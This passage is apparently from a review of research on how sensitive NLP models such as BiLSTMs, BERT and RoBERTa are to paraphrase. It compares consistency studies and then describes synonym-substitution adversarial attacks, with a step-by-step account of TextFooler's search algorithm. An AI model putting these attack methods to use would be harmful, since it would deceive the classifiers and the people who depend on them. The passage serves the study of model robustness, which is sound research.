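The researchers took 250 problems from each of the four sources, 1,000 in all. Crowd workers reworded the update or the two hypotheses and left the context unchanged. For each problem, three workers wrote three versions each. A rewording had to keep the correct label, fit the situation, and not contradict the context. For an update about two skateboarders adjusting their wheels as they walk, the researchers accepted a version in which the men change the settings on their wheels and rejected one in which they re-wax their boards.

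One of the researchers then checked every paraphrase in its context, which left 7,782, or between seven and nine per problem on average. To test this judgement, a second researcher and two outside annotators assessed a sample of 100. The four agreed closely, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is much stronger evidence that the labels hold than an automatic similarity score would be.

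### Bag of words, BiLSTM, RoBERTa and DeBERTa

For each source, Srikanth and colleagues trained several models on the same examples. The simplest was a bag-of-words classifier that used words and short word sequences. Another was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) that started from GloVe vectors. They used ordinary fine-tuning for RoBERTa Large and for DeBERTa-v3 Large, another pretrained transformer, from 2021. The table gives the δ-SNLI results, corrected for how the researchers sampled the problems. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas above.

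| Model | Accuracy on paraphrases | Consistency | Floor at that accuracy | Share due to phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.6 | 80.9 | 50.1 | 38 |
| BiLSTM | 60.4 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 54 |
| RoBERTa | 84.6 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 38 |
| DeBERTa | 80.5 | 84.1 | 68.6 | 51 |

On δ-SNLI, the BiLSTM got one phrasing of a problem right and another wrong 26% of the time, compared with 10% for RoBERTa. Accuracy explains some of this difference, because the lowest consistency possible at RoBERTa's accuracy is nearly 22 points higher than at the BiLSTM's. But phrasing also accounts for a smaller share of the variance in RoBERTa's correctness, 38% against 54%, so its advantage isn't only a by-product of accuracy. The shares are similar on the other two δ-NLI sources. The BiLSTM's is 53% on δ-ATOMIC and 57% on δ-SOCIAL, and RoBERTa's is 37% and 38%.

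RoBERTa's right answers on δ-SNLI are more likely than the BiLSTM's to stay right when a problem is paraphrased, but its wrong answers are just as sensitive to wording. The probability of being right on both of two phrasings is A − (1 − P_C)/2. Using the same numbers as above, if the BiLSTM gets one phrasing right, it has a 79% chance of getting another right, compared with 94% for RoBERTa. After a wrong answer, both models have about a one in three chance of getting another phrasing right.

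All these consistencies are probably a little too high. Each θ comes from about eight paraphrases, and squaring it includes pairs of a paraphrase with itself, which always agree. The disagreement between different phrasings is therefore about one-seventh larger than the formula gives, which makes it roughly 11% for RoBERTa and 29% for the BiLSTM. The ranking stays the same, because the correction multiplies every model's disagreement by about the same factor.

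### A model that ignores the wording is perfectly consistent

On α-NLI the BiLSTM has a consistency of 100%, compared with 86.3% for RoBERTa after the correction. This doesn't make the BiLSTM more robust, because its accuracy is 51.6% on a task with two options. It evidently failed to learn the task and gives answers that don't depend on the hypotheses. A model would do this if it always picked the first option, or if it used only the two observations, which the paraphrases leave unchanged. The bag-of-words model has the same problem, with 100% consistency and 52.4% accuracy.

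The share due to phrasing doesn't avoid this problem, since it is 0% for any model whose answers never change. Milder cases are harder to notice. In the δ-SNLI table, the bag-of-words model has the same 38% share as RoBERTa, but its accuracy is barely above chance. It probably favours one label whatever the wording. Srikanth and colleagues also tested GPT-3 Curie with a prompt and no fine-tuning, and it was 88% consistent on the same problems but only 51% accurate. High consistency or a low share is therefore evidence of robustness only if the model has clearly learned the task. The BiLSTM meets this condition weakly on δ-SNLI, with 68.0% accuracy on the full test set.

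### Problems chosen by RoBERTa's confidence

The sampling causes a less obvious problem. To get examples of varying difficulty, Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa Large and recorded the probability it gave to the correct label of each candidate. They then drew about equally from each 10-point range of probability, separately for examples that an automatic filter had classed as easy and as difficult.

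As a result, RoBERTa got about half of the chosen problems wrong in their original wording. On δ-SNLI, its accuracy was 51.2% on the chosen problems and 86.7% on the full test set. The sample also contains many problems on which RoBERTa was undecided, where a small change of wording can change its answer. The selection did not use the BiLSTM's confidence, and the BiLSTM's accuracy differed much less, at 62.0% on the chosen problems and 68.0% on the full test set.

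This is why the uncorrected consistencies on δ-SNLI are nearly equal, at 73.2% for the BiLSTM and 74.8% for RoBERTa. A reader who saw only these figures might conclude that pretraining made no difference.

| Source | | BiLSTM | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ-SNLI | Uncorrected | 73.2 | 74.8 | 82.8 |
| | Corrected | 74.2 | 90.1 | 84.1 |
| δ-ATOMIC | Uncorrected | 73.1 | 76.2 | 82.7 |
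| | Corrected | 74.8 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| δ-SOCIAL | Uncorrected | 71.7 | 74.3 | 82.2 |
| | Corrected | 72.8 | 91.9 | 83.7 |

The correction weights each problem by how common its confidence level is in the full test set. Suppose 80% of the test problems have a confidence above 90% but only 10% of the chosen problems do. Each of those chosen problems then counts eight times as much as before, and problems from rare confidence levels count less.

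Srikanth and colleagues don't say whose confidence sets the weights for models other than RoBERTa, but their α-NLI figures suggest that each model's own does. After the correction, accuracy on the paraphrases is 51.6% for the BiLSTM and 52.4% for the bag-of-words model, exactly the same as on the full test set. A model whose answers never vary within a set of paraphrases would always show this match if its own confidence set the weights, but only by coincidence if RoBERTa's did.

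If that reading is right, the correction works well for RoBERTa and less well for the others. Reweighting corrects the mix of confidence levels but not the mix of problems within each level. For example, among problems on which the BiLSTM is 70% confident, the sample still contains too many that are hard for RoBERTa. If those problems are also harder than average for the BiLSTM, its corrected scores are too low.

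DeBERTa's results suggest that this happens. DeBERTa beat RoBERTa on the full test set of all four sources, by 91.2% to 86.7% on δ-SNLI, but its corrected accuracy on the paraphrases is lower than RoBERTa's on three of the four. This reversal may partly reflect a real weakness on reworded problems, since DeBERTa's accuracy on α-NLI fell from 85.6% on the chosen originals to 73.5% on their paraphrases. But the ranking by consistency also depends on the correction. DeBERTa's consistency is six to eight points higher than RoBERTa's on every δ-NLI source before the correction, and six to eight points lower on two of them after it.

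The corrected figures therefore slightly favor RoBERTa, and the uncorrected ones favor the BiLSTM. The true difference in consistency between the two models on δ-SNLI is probably between 2 and 16 points.

Comparing the BiLSTM with DeBERTa avoids much of the problem, because neither model was used to choose the sample. DeBERTa is more consistent on all three δ-NLI sources, by 10 to 13 points, with or without the correction. Its share due to phrasing is also always lower than the BiLSTM's, but the gap varies widely. On δ-SNLI, DeBERTa's share is 41% and the BiLSTM's is 55% without the correction, compared with 51% and 54% with it. Any remaining bias probably works against DeBERTa, since problems that are hard for one pretrained transformer are likely to be hard for another.

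The pretrained transformers were more consistent than the BiLSTM on human paraphrases, most likely by more than their accuracy alone would explain. The comparison doesn't show that pretraining was the cause. Srikanth and colleagues examined that question separately by varying the amount of pretraining and fine-tuning data.

### Human and machine paraphrases

Most tests of paraphrase robustness use sentences that a program rewrote, because paying people to write them is slow and expensive. To check whether using a program matters, Srikanth and colleagues had a dedicated paraphrasing model and a version of GPT-3 reword the same updates and hypotheses. Unlike the crowd workers, the two systems weren't given the context. One of the researchers then removed the invalid results, which left 7,295 paraphrased problems.

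RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine paraphrases than on the human ones for three of the four sources. The exception was δ-SOCIAL, perhaps because its problems have no premise that a person could draw on when rewording. The machine paraphrases were also closer to the originals. On δ-SNLI, they differed in wording by an average of 24 points out of 100, compared with 34 for the human paraphrases, and scored 76 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 67. Some human paraphrases added small details, which the label-preserving rule allows.

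Tests with machine paraphrases therefore probably overstate how consistent a model's answers would be with real users. The human paraphrases may also measure more than sensitivity to wording, because one that adds a detail may require slightly different reasoning.

Crude shortcuts do not seem to explain the changes. In many inference datasets the wording of one sentence gives away the label, so a model that relied on such cues could fail when a paraphrase removed them. Srikanth and colleagues trained a second RoBERTa on the updates alone and used it to identify which problems probably contained a giveaway. The normal RoBERTa's corrected consistency was 91.4% on problems that probably contained a giveaway and 84.0% on those that probably didn't in δ-SNLI, 87.4% and 86.5% in δ-ATOMIC, and 90.9% and 93.5% in δ-SOCIAL. If giveaways were the main cause, the model should have been clearly more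 consistent on the problems without them, but it was less consistent on those problems in two of the three datasets.

### Rewording news sentences

*Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test, built from the 2,400 test pairs of the first three Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges. These ask whether one sentence, usually from a news text, implies another. A neural paraphraser produced 14,400 rewordings. The researchers discarded those that shared too many words with the original, and crowd workers rated the rest for grammar and similarity in meaning. That left 1,178 pairs with at least one reworded sentence. The researchers read these and removed 52 because the rewording might have changed the right answer, even though the crowd workers had accepted the sentences as close in meaning. The final dataset,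 PaRTE, has 1,126 pairs.

They trained the models on MultiNLI because the RTE training sets are too small for large networks. They counted how often a model's answer to the reworded pair differed from its answer to the original. With only two possible answers, every change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so 100% minus the percentage of changed answers estimates consistency. The last column of the table gives the share due to phrasing, calculated from the formula with the average of the two accuracies as A.

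| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Answers changed | Share due to phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 54.0 | 54.7 | 15.3 | 31 |
| BiLSTM | 51.6 | 51.2 | 16.7 | 33 |
| BERT Large | 72.1 | 72.6 | 9.5 | 24 |
| RoBERTa Large | 83.8 | 82.6 | 8.0 | 29 |

The two older models, both with GloVe vectors, changed their answers about twice as often as RoBERTa. GPT-3, which answered from a prompt without fine-tuning, was more accurate than BERT but changed more of its answers (10.1%). BERT's accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, although 107 of its answers changed. About 56 of them must have gone from wrong to right and 51 from right to wrong, so accuracy alone would not show how many changed.

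However, PaRTE is weak evidence that pretraining helped. The BiLSTM got 66.7% on MultiNLI but was close to chance on the RTE pairs, so it had already failed on the new source before any paraphrasing. The test combines natural shift with paraphrase, and we can learn little about how rewording affects correct understanding from a model that is nearly guessing. After adjusting for accuracy, the differences between the models are also small, and BERT does better than RoBERTa.

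Two of Verma and colleagues' other results agree with the ParaNLU figures. RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its answers when it had been right on the original pair and 20.9% when it had been wrong. More rewording also caused more changes, with the transformers changing 12–14% of their answers when the paraphraser had rewritten both sentences of a pair. These rates are likely to be lower than they would be for freer human paraphrases, because crowd workers had approved only close paraphrases and each pair has just one rewording.

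### Paraphrased questions

In the test closest in time to the original claims about BERT, it was far more accurate than older models but no more robust to ordinary rewordings. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, used a neural network to reword SQuAD questions and kept 1,062 that two crowd workers had both accepted as equivalent to the original. On these questions BERT lost 3.2 points of F1 (from 90.8 to 87.6), while two LSTM models, BiDAF and DrQA, lost 3.3 (from 76.9 to 73.5) and 2.0 (from 76.3 to 74.3). Gan and Ng also wrote 56 harder questions by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the paragraph. On these BERT lost 26.1 points, DrQA 32.1 and BiDAF 43.3, although with so few questions a single answer can move the average by almost two points. Neither result measures the models' consistency, since the same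 drop in average score can come from different numbers of changed answers. Adding 25,000 machine-paraphrased questions to the training data recovered only about a third of BERT's loss on the ordinary rewordings, which suggests that its sensitivity wasn't just due to a lack of varied questions in SQuAD.

### Facts that depend on the phrasing

Fine-tuning can add or remove sensitivity to wording, so it is also useful to test pretrained models before fine-tuning. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) did this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* by asking models to fill in blanks in paraphrased statements of fact, for instance the name of the network on which the series *Homeland* "premiered" or "originally aired". Their dataset, ParaRel, contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a country's capital or a product's maker. Experts wrote or checked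 all the patterns, and in a separate test graduate students agreed with the experts on 95.5% of the paraphrases.

Consistency here is the share of pattern pairs for which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong, averaged over the 31 relations that have only one correct answer. The models could choose only among plausible answers, such as cities for a place of birth, which makes the task easier.

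| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| BERT Base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT Large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa Base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa Large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT Base | 29.8 | 49.8 | 16.7 |
| ALBERT XXLarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |

No pretrained model gave the same answer to much more than 60% of the paraphrase pairs. When BERT Large completed three sentences about the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, it answered Amsterdam, Madagascar and Luxembourg. Consistency also varied between relations, from 92% for capitals to 44% for ownership in BERT Large. Patterns that differed only in syntax still produced different answers about a third of the time.

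These figures aren't comparable with RoBERTa's 90% on δ-SNLI, because a model that picks at random between two labels agrees with itself half the time, while one that picks from a long list of cities almost never does. The study also didn't test an LSTM, so it doesn't show whether pretrained models were more consistent than earlier networks. It does show that large-scale pretraining alone did not make a model's answers independent of wording.

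RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT but was less consistent at both model sizes. Elazar and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia, which supplied most of BERT's text but only a small part of RoBERTa's, is the best single source of facts, and that RoBERTa's other text diluted or contradicted it. They did not test this explanation, which concerns knowledge of facts more than understanding of paraphrase. BERT Large was indeed more consistent on facts it could produce with at least one pattern (65.2%) than on the others (48.1%).

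The researchers also tried to train consistency directly by continuing BERT Base's pretraining on three relations, with a penalty whenever two patterns led to different predictions. On 25 relations not used in this training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they dropped the blank-filling exercise and kept only the penalty, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, because a model can avoid the penalty by giving the same answer to everything. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, the improved BERT did no better than the ordinary one on Gan and Ng's paraphrased questions.

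## Searching for synonyms that change the answer

A synonym attack tries many rewordings on one model and keeps those that push it towards a wrong answer, whereas the paraphrases in ParaNLU and PaRTE were written without reference to any model's answers. The best-known attack of the period is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019. It cut an LSTM's accuracy on IMDb film reviews from 89.8% to 0.3% and BERT's from 90.9% to 13.6%. BERT was therefore more robust than the LSTM on these reviews, but it still got most of them wrong under attack. Some later attacks nearly eliminated this difference, and one reversed it.

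### How TextFooler chooses its words

TextFooler treats the model as a black box. It can submit any text and read the probability the model assigns to each label, but it has no access to the model's weights or training data. Each submission counts as one query.

The program starts by ranking the words. It deletes each word in turn, queries the model on the shortened text and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. Write F(X) for the probability of the correct label on text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. The importance of w is

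I(w) = F(X) − F(X∖w).

If deleting a word changes the model's answer, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score, which moves the word up the ranking. It then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them would damage the grammar.

Starting with the most important word, the program looks for a replacement as follows:

1. It collects up to 50 words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the vector of the original word. The vectors come from a set that other researchers had adjusted for finding synonyms.
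2. It keeps only the candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. It discards candidates that change this vector too much.
4. It queries the model on each version that is left. If any of them changes the answer, the program picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and goes on to the next word.

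The attack fails if the program reaches the end of its list and the answer is still correct.

In step 3 of the published pseudocode, the similarity check compares each new version with the current text, which may already contain replacements, although the prose describes a comparison with the original. Several small changes could each pass such a check while together moving the text away from its original meaning.

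### One film review, step by step

The review about characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" shows how the steps fit together. Eight of its twelve words remain after the program drops "the", "in", "are" and "from". Jin and colleagues published the result of this attack on the LSTM but not the intermediate scores, so the probabilities and the order of the steps in this example are invented.

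Suppose the LSTM gives the label "negative" a probability of 0.90. Removing "contrived" lowers the probability to 0.62, so the word has an importance of 0.28, the highest in the review. The program tries its synonyms, and "engineered" lowers the probability most, to 0.71. The label is still "negative", so the program keeps "engineered" and moves on to "totally". Replacing it with "fully" lowers the probability to 0.58. Finally, replacing "situations" with "circumstances" lowers it to 0.44, so the LSTM labels the review positive and the program stops. Jin and colleagues' raters and later critics disagree on whether a reader would accept such a rewrite as the same review.

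This procedure is greedy, meaning it settles one word at a time and never goes back. If each of the eight words had ten acceptable replacements, the review would have 11^8, or about 214 million, versions. TextFooler would test at most 80 of them, so it can easily miss a damaging combination.

### What the attack did to each model

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test examples from each dataset. For classification, they compared the LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT Base on film reviews (IMDb and the single-sentence MR), Yelp reviews, news topics (AG) and fake news.

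After-attack accuracy counts every test example, including those that the model got wrong before the attack. The attack success rate counts only the answers that were right to begin with:

success rate = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

For the LSTM on IMDb, this gives (89.8 − 0.3) / 89.8 = 99.7%, the rate Jin and colleagues published. The same formula gives the other rates in the table.

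| Dataset | LSTM accuracy | LSTM success rate | BERT accuracy | BERT success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.7 → 3.1 | 96.2 | 86.0 → 11.5 | 86.6 |
| IMDb | 89.8 → 0.3 | 99.7 | 90.9 → 13.6 | 85.0 |
| Yelp | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.8 | 97.0 → 6.6 | 93.2 |
| AG | 91.3 → 3.8 | 95.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 | 86.7 |
| Fake news | 94.0 → 16.4 | 82.6 | 97.8 → 19.3 | 80.3 |

These accuracies come from the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly different figures, such as a drop from 95.6% to 6.8% for BERT on Yelp.

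BERT kept a small advantage in classification. On MR, IMDb and AG, about one in seven of its correct answers survived the attack, compared with at most one in 24 for the LSTM. With roughly 900 attacked texts per dataset, chance can't explain these gaps, but it could explain the gap on fake news. The convolutional network did about as badly as the LSTM, and its accuracy on IMDb fell to 0.0%.

On NLI the advantage almost disappears. The older models there were InferSent and ESIM, both LSTM-based.

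| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | InferSent | 84.3 → 3.5 | 95.8 | 18.0% |
| SNLI | ESIM | 86.5 → 5.1 | 94.1 | 18.1% |
| SNLI | BERT | 89.4 → 4.0 | 95.5 | 18.5% |
| MultiNLI | InferSent | 70.9 → 6.7 | 90.6 | 13.8% |
| MultiNLI | ESIM | 77.6 → 7.7 | 90.1 | 14.5% |
| MultiNLI | BERT | 85.1 → 9.6 | 88.7 | 15.2% |

The MultiNLI rows are for test pairs from the same genres as the training data. They also show why after-attack accuracy and attack success rate can give different impressions. BERT's accuracy after the attack is nearly three points higher than InferSent's, but its accuracy before the attack was 14 points higher, and the success rates differ by only two points.

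On NLI, TextFooler changed only the hypothesis, the second sentence of each pair. Hypotheses in SNLI average eight words, so it needed to change only one or two. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports results for TextFooler when it changed the premise instead. BERT then kept 20.8% accuracy on SNLI, even though TextFooler changed a third of the premise's words, and 25.3% on MultiNLI. The paper gives no such figures for InferSent or ESIM, so the near-tie on NLI is a result about hypotheses only.

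### What an unlimited search hides

TextFooler can change any number of words, and it stops only when the model's answer changes or it runs out of words to try. After-attack accuracy therefore shows whether TextFooler found a version that changes the answer, but not how much searching that took. IMDb reviews average 215 words, which gives the program enough chances to bring the accuracy of very different models close to zero.

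The cost of the attack shows more of the difference:

| Dataset | Words changed, LSTM | Words changed, BERT | Queries, LSTM | Queries, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 14.9% | 16.7% | 126 | 166 |
| IMDb | 5.1% | 6.1% | 666 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 10.6% | 13.9% | 629 | 827 |
| AG | 18.6% | 22.0% | 273 | 357 |
| Fake news | 10.1% | 11.7% | 3,343 | 4,403 |

On every dataset, the program had to change more words to fool BERT than to fool the LSTM, about 13 against 11 on IMDb. Attacking BERT also took about 30% more queries on four of the datasets and 70% more on IMDb. If the query averages include failed attacks, they exaggerate how much harder the successful ones were. A failed attack tries candidates for every content word in the review, and many more attacks failed against BERT than against the LSTM.

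Varying a limit on the number of changes would turn a single after-attack accuracy into a curve, starting at the original accuracy with zero changes and ending at TextFooler's figure. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) plotted such curves in *BAE* for TREC, a dataset of short questions classified by type. The models stayed fairly accurate when attacks changed up to 20% of the words, and raising the limit beyond 40–50% lowered accuracy little further. Because the questions are so short, a 50% limit still allowed only three or four changes.

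### Attacks that change one word

In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) let their attacks replace only one word. They compared BERT with a bidirectional LSTM that had an attention layer. On Yelp, they also tested a three-layer BERT without pretraining. To remove differences in ordinary accuracy, they attacked 100 texts that all the models had classified correctly. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

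| How the attack chose the word and its replacement | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, small BERT | MultiNLI, LSTM | MultiNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random replacement | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| Any word, synonym from a list | 27 | 6 | 15 | 63 | 56 |
| Word chosen by its attention score (best variant) | 62 | 17 | 35 | 78 | 54 |
| Most influential word, any replacement | 79 | 52 | 53 | 95 | 75 |
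| Most influential word, replacement that changes the sentence vector least | 78 | 50 | 53 | 95 | 75 |

The synonym attack comes closest to testing paraphrase. One synonym was enough to fool the LSTM on 27% of the Yelp reviews and BERT on 6%. TextFooler, which has no such limit on replacements, succeeded on 97.8% and 93.2%, nearly erasing the difference between the models. On MultiNLI, the synonym attack's success rates were much closer, at 63% and 56%, a difference within sampling error for 100 texts.

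The other attacks are weaker tests of paraphrase robustness because their replacements need not be synonyms. One of them changed "absolutely great" to "absolutely great soluble". Hsieh and colleagues asked people to label the Yelp reviews from the last attack in the table. These labels matched the originals for 68.8% of the reviews altered to fool BERT, and for 52.1% of those altered to fool the LSTM, which is close to guessing. Many of the LSTM's changed answers may therefore not have been errors.

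Hsieh and colleagues concluded that networks built on self-attention, which a transformer uses to mix the vectors of all the words, are more robust than recurrent ones whether or not they are pretrained. Their results mostly support this. The small BERT was less accurate than the LSTM on the full Yelp test set (87.3% against 90.7%) but harder to fool with most of the attacks. The exception was an attack that replaced the word with the lowest attention score, which fooled the small BERT 32% of the time and the LSTM 16%. In machine translation, an attack that could change up to three words forced a chosen keyword into an LSTM's output in 27.5% of attempts and into a transformer's in 10.5%. That transformer had been trained only to translate, so pretraining does not explain its advantage.

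### Stronger searches

TextFooler's greedy search may have made BERT look more robust than it was. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) in effect tested this in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* by separating the choice of replacement words from the search and trying different combinations of the two.

Sources of replacements included WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms, and HowNet, which labels each word with its basic units of meaning so that words with the same labels can replace each other. HowNet offers about four times as many replacements per word, but its matches are looser, allowing "pie" to become "cheese".

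The greedy search resembles TextFooler's. Zang and colleagues used it instead of TextFooler because it did better in almost all their experiments. The genetic and particle swarm searches each keep 60 altered versions of a text and change them over up to 20 rounds. In the swarm search, each version moves towards the best one found so far, and random changes keep the versions from becoming too alike. A replacement that looks useless by itself can therefore remain until another replacement makes it effective.

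They attacked a bidirectional LSTM with GloVe vectors and BERT Base, using 1,000 texts per dataset that the model had classified correctly, and discarded any altered text with more than 25% of its words changed. The success rates are:

| Replacements | Search | IMDb, LSTM | IMDb, BERT | SST-2, LSTM | SST-2, BERT | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Greedy | 87.2 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
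| WordNet | Genetic | 95.5 | 92.9 | 73.0 | 78.4 | 51.4 | 56.0 |
| WordNet | Particle swarm | 98.7 | 96.2 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| HowNet | Greedy | 95.2 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 66.3 |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 100.0 | 98.7 | 93.8 | 91.2 | 73.4 | 78.9 |

(The published results also include two rows that agree in all six figures, probably because of a copying error, and this table omits both.)

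Under greedy search, BERT is ahead on all three datasets, by 14 points on IMDb with either source of replacements. Under swarm search, its lead on IMDb shrinks to between one and three points. Its lead on SNLI under swarm search disappears with WordNet and becomes a deficit of more than five points with HowNet. Both searches use the same replacements and limit, so BERT's lead under greedy search came largely from damaging versions that the search missed. The same probably applies to part of BERT's lead in TextFooler's tables.

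Li and colleagues reached a similar result on IMDb with a different source of replacement words. Their attack is also greedy, but it uses a pretrained BERT to suggest words for each position and tries the 48 most likely. Accuracy fell from 89.8% to 10.2% for the LSTM and from 90.9% to 11.4% for BERT Base, giving attack success rates of 88.6% and 87.5%. The attack still changed more of the words for BERT (4.4% against 2.7%). On Yelp, accuracy under attack was 5.1% for BERT Base and 1.1% for the LSTM.

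BERT was not always more robust than an LSTM, even to TextFooler. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler on seven datasets, its success rate was lower against BERT than against the LSTM on IMDb, MR and Subj, a test of whether sentences are subjective, but higher on the other four. The largest difference in the LSTM's favour was on MPQA, a dataset of opinions, where BERT's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 36.2% and the LSTM's from 89.4% to 48.5%. Both models' accuracy under attack was higher than in Jin and colleagues' experiments, usually between 20% and 50%. On IMDb, Yelp and the Amazon reviews every accuracy is a whole number, which suggests test sets of about 100 reviews, so small differences there mean little. Garg and Ramakrishnan nevertheless described BERT as more robust than the LSTM to both TextFooler and their own attacks.

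The clearest result against BERT comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022). Their attack, *SemAttack*, has full access to the model and uses its gradients, which show how small changes to the word vectors would affect the answer. They tested it on BERT and on an LSTM with a self-attention layer, using Yelp reviews with five possible star ratings. Both models started at about 70.5% accuracy. With WordNet synonyms, the attack succeeded 84.6% of the time against BERT and 47.9% against the LSTM. With all its types of replacement combined, including misspellings, it succeeded 97.6% of the time against BERT while changing 4.3% of the words, and 88.1% of the time against the LSTM while changing 19.2%. Misspellings, used alone, were the only type of replacement that worked better against the LSTM (67.2%) than against BERT (42.4%).

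Some of the LSTM's resistance probably reflects a weakness of gradient-based searches. Wang and colleagues also ran HotFlip, an older gradient-based attack that can replace a word with any other word. It should therefore succeed more often than an attack limited to synonyms, but it fooled the LSTM only 16.3% of the time because it failed to find damaging replacements that existed. Wang and colleagues credit the self-attention layer for the LSTM's robustness, but the LSTM that Hsieh and colleagues tested also had an attention layer and was easier to fool than BERT.

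### Random positions

Jin and colleagues also ran a milder version of their attack on BERT, in which they picked the words to replace at random. They changed the same share of words as before and still chose the synonyms by their effect on the model.

| Dataset | Before the attack | Random positions | Most important words first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 68.3 | 11.5 |
| AG | 94.2 | 80.8 | 12.5 |
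| SNLI | 89.4 | 59.2 | 4.0 |

Replacing words at random positions did between 16% and 35% as much damage as the full attack, so BERT's near-zero scores depend heavily on finding the few words that matter most. The program still picked the most harmful synonym at each position, so even this test doesn't measure average robustness to paraphrase. BERT would presumably have kept more accuracy if the synonyms had been chosen without regard to their effect on the model. Jin and colleagues did not repeat the test on the LSTM, so it can't show which model is more robust when the positions are random.

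The size of the effect also depends on whether the share of changed words is held constant. When Li and colleagues randomised the order in which their attack on MultiNLI changed words, they let it change more of them to compensate (12.2% instead of 8.8%). BERT's accuracy fell to 20.2%, compared with 7.9% when the attack began with the most important words.

### Texts written to fool another model

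Researchers can also test a model on the altered texts that fooled another model, without running a new search. The table gives each model's accuracy on texts that fooled the other. BERT is the Base version. In the NLI rows for Jin and colleagues and for Li and colleagues, the LSTM-based model is ESIM.

| Experiment | Dataset | BERT on texts that fooled the LSTM | LSTM on texts that fooled BERT |
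|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | IMDb | 87.9 | 85.1 |
| Li and colleagues | IMDb | 83 | 78 |
| Zang and colleagues, HowNet and swarm | IMDb | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| Jin and colleagues | SNLI | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Zang and colleagues, HowNet and swarm | SNLI | 59.5 | 46.9 |
| Li and colleagues | MultiNLI | 60 | 59 |

Testing a model on a fixed set of valid rewordings can reveal a weakness, because its worst-case accuracy on the same texts can't be higher than its accuracy on that set. But it can be much lower. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the reworded IMDb reviews that had fooled the LSTM, but a search aimed at BERT reduced its accuracy to 13.6%.

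A fixed set also can't fairly compare the model it was built against with any other. Every review in Jin and colleagues' first IMDb set fooled the LSTM, so the LSTM scores 0% on that set and BERT scores 87.9%. On the set built against BERT, BERT scores 0% and the LSTM 85.1%. Either model can look far more robust, depending on which set is used. Testing both directions, as in the table, is fairer. On IMDb the results are then close, with BERT ahead in two of the three experiments and the LSTM in the other.

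When altered texts are chosen because they fool one model, it is safer to use them to compare other models, but the results still depend on which model the texts were chosen to fool. On MultiNLI, the texts that fooled BERT Base in Li and colleagues' experiment left BERT Large with 43% accuracy and ESIM with 59%, as we might expect if related models share weaknesses. On IMDb, however, BERT Large did better than the LSTM, with 86% accuracy against 78%. Jin and colleagues wrote that texts aimed at BERT, the most accurate model, transferred best to the others, but their table supports this only for ESIM. For example, texts aimed at the LSTM lowered the convolutional network's accuracy more than texts aimed at BERT did.

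Adversarial texts transferred much better in NLI than in sentiment classification. Different models may share more weaknesses on NLI, but some of the edits may also have changed the correct answer, in which case a good model should change its answer too. Jin and colleagues noted in their error analysis that a premise describing a kid running entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running." The SNLI texts that Wang and colleagues generated against BERT had a success rate of 83.0% against DeBERTa Large, which gets 92.8% of the original SNLI pairs right. Their human checks covered Yelp reviews and Chinese news but not SNLI, so we can't tell how many of those successes were real mistakes by the model.

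## Whether the attacks' synonyms keep the meaning

When a synonym attack changes a model's answer, researchers count an error. This is right only if the edit is valid, meaning that it preserves the text's meaning and correct label. If "riveting" becomes "baffling" in a favourable review and the model switches to "negative", the new answer may be correct. The very low accuracies of BERT and the LSTM under attack therefore depend on the assumption that the edits are valid. Jin and colleagues had people check this and found the edits mostly sound. Later researchers asked more specific questions and found that most edits changed the meaning, although many left the label intact.

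### Jin and colleagues' human study

Jin and colleagues took 100 film reviews from MR that TextFooler had altered to fool the LSTM, and 100 sentence pairs from SNLI that it had altered to fool BERT. Human judges labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, rated the grammar, and said whether each altered text was similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). Two native English speakers with a university-level education did each task.

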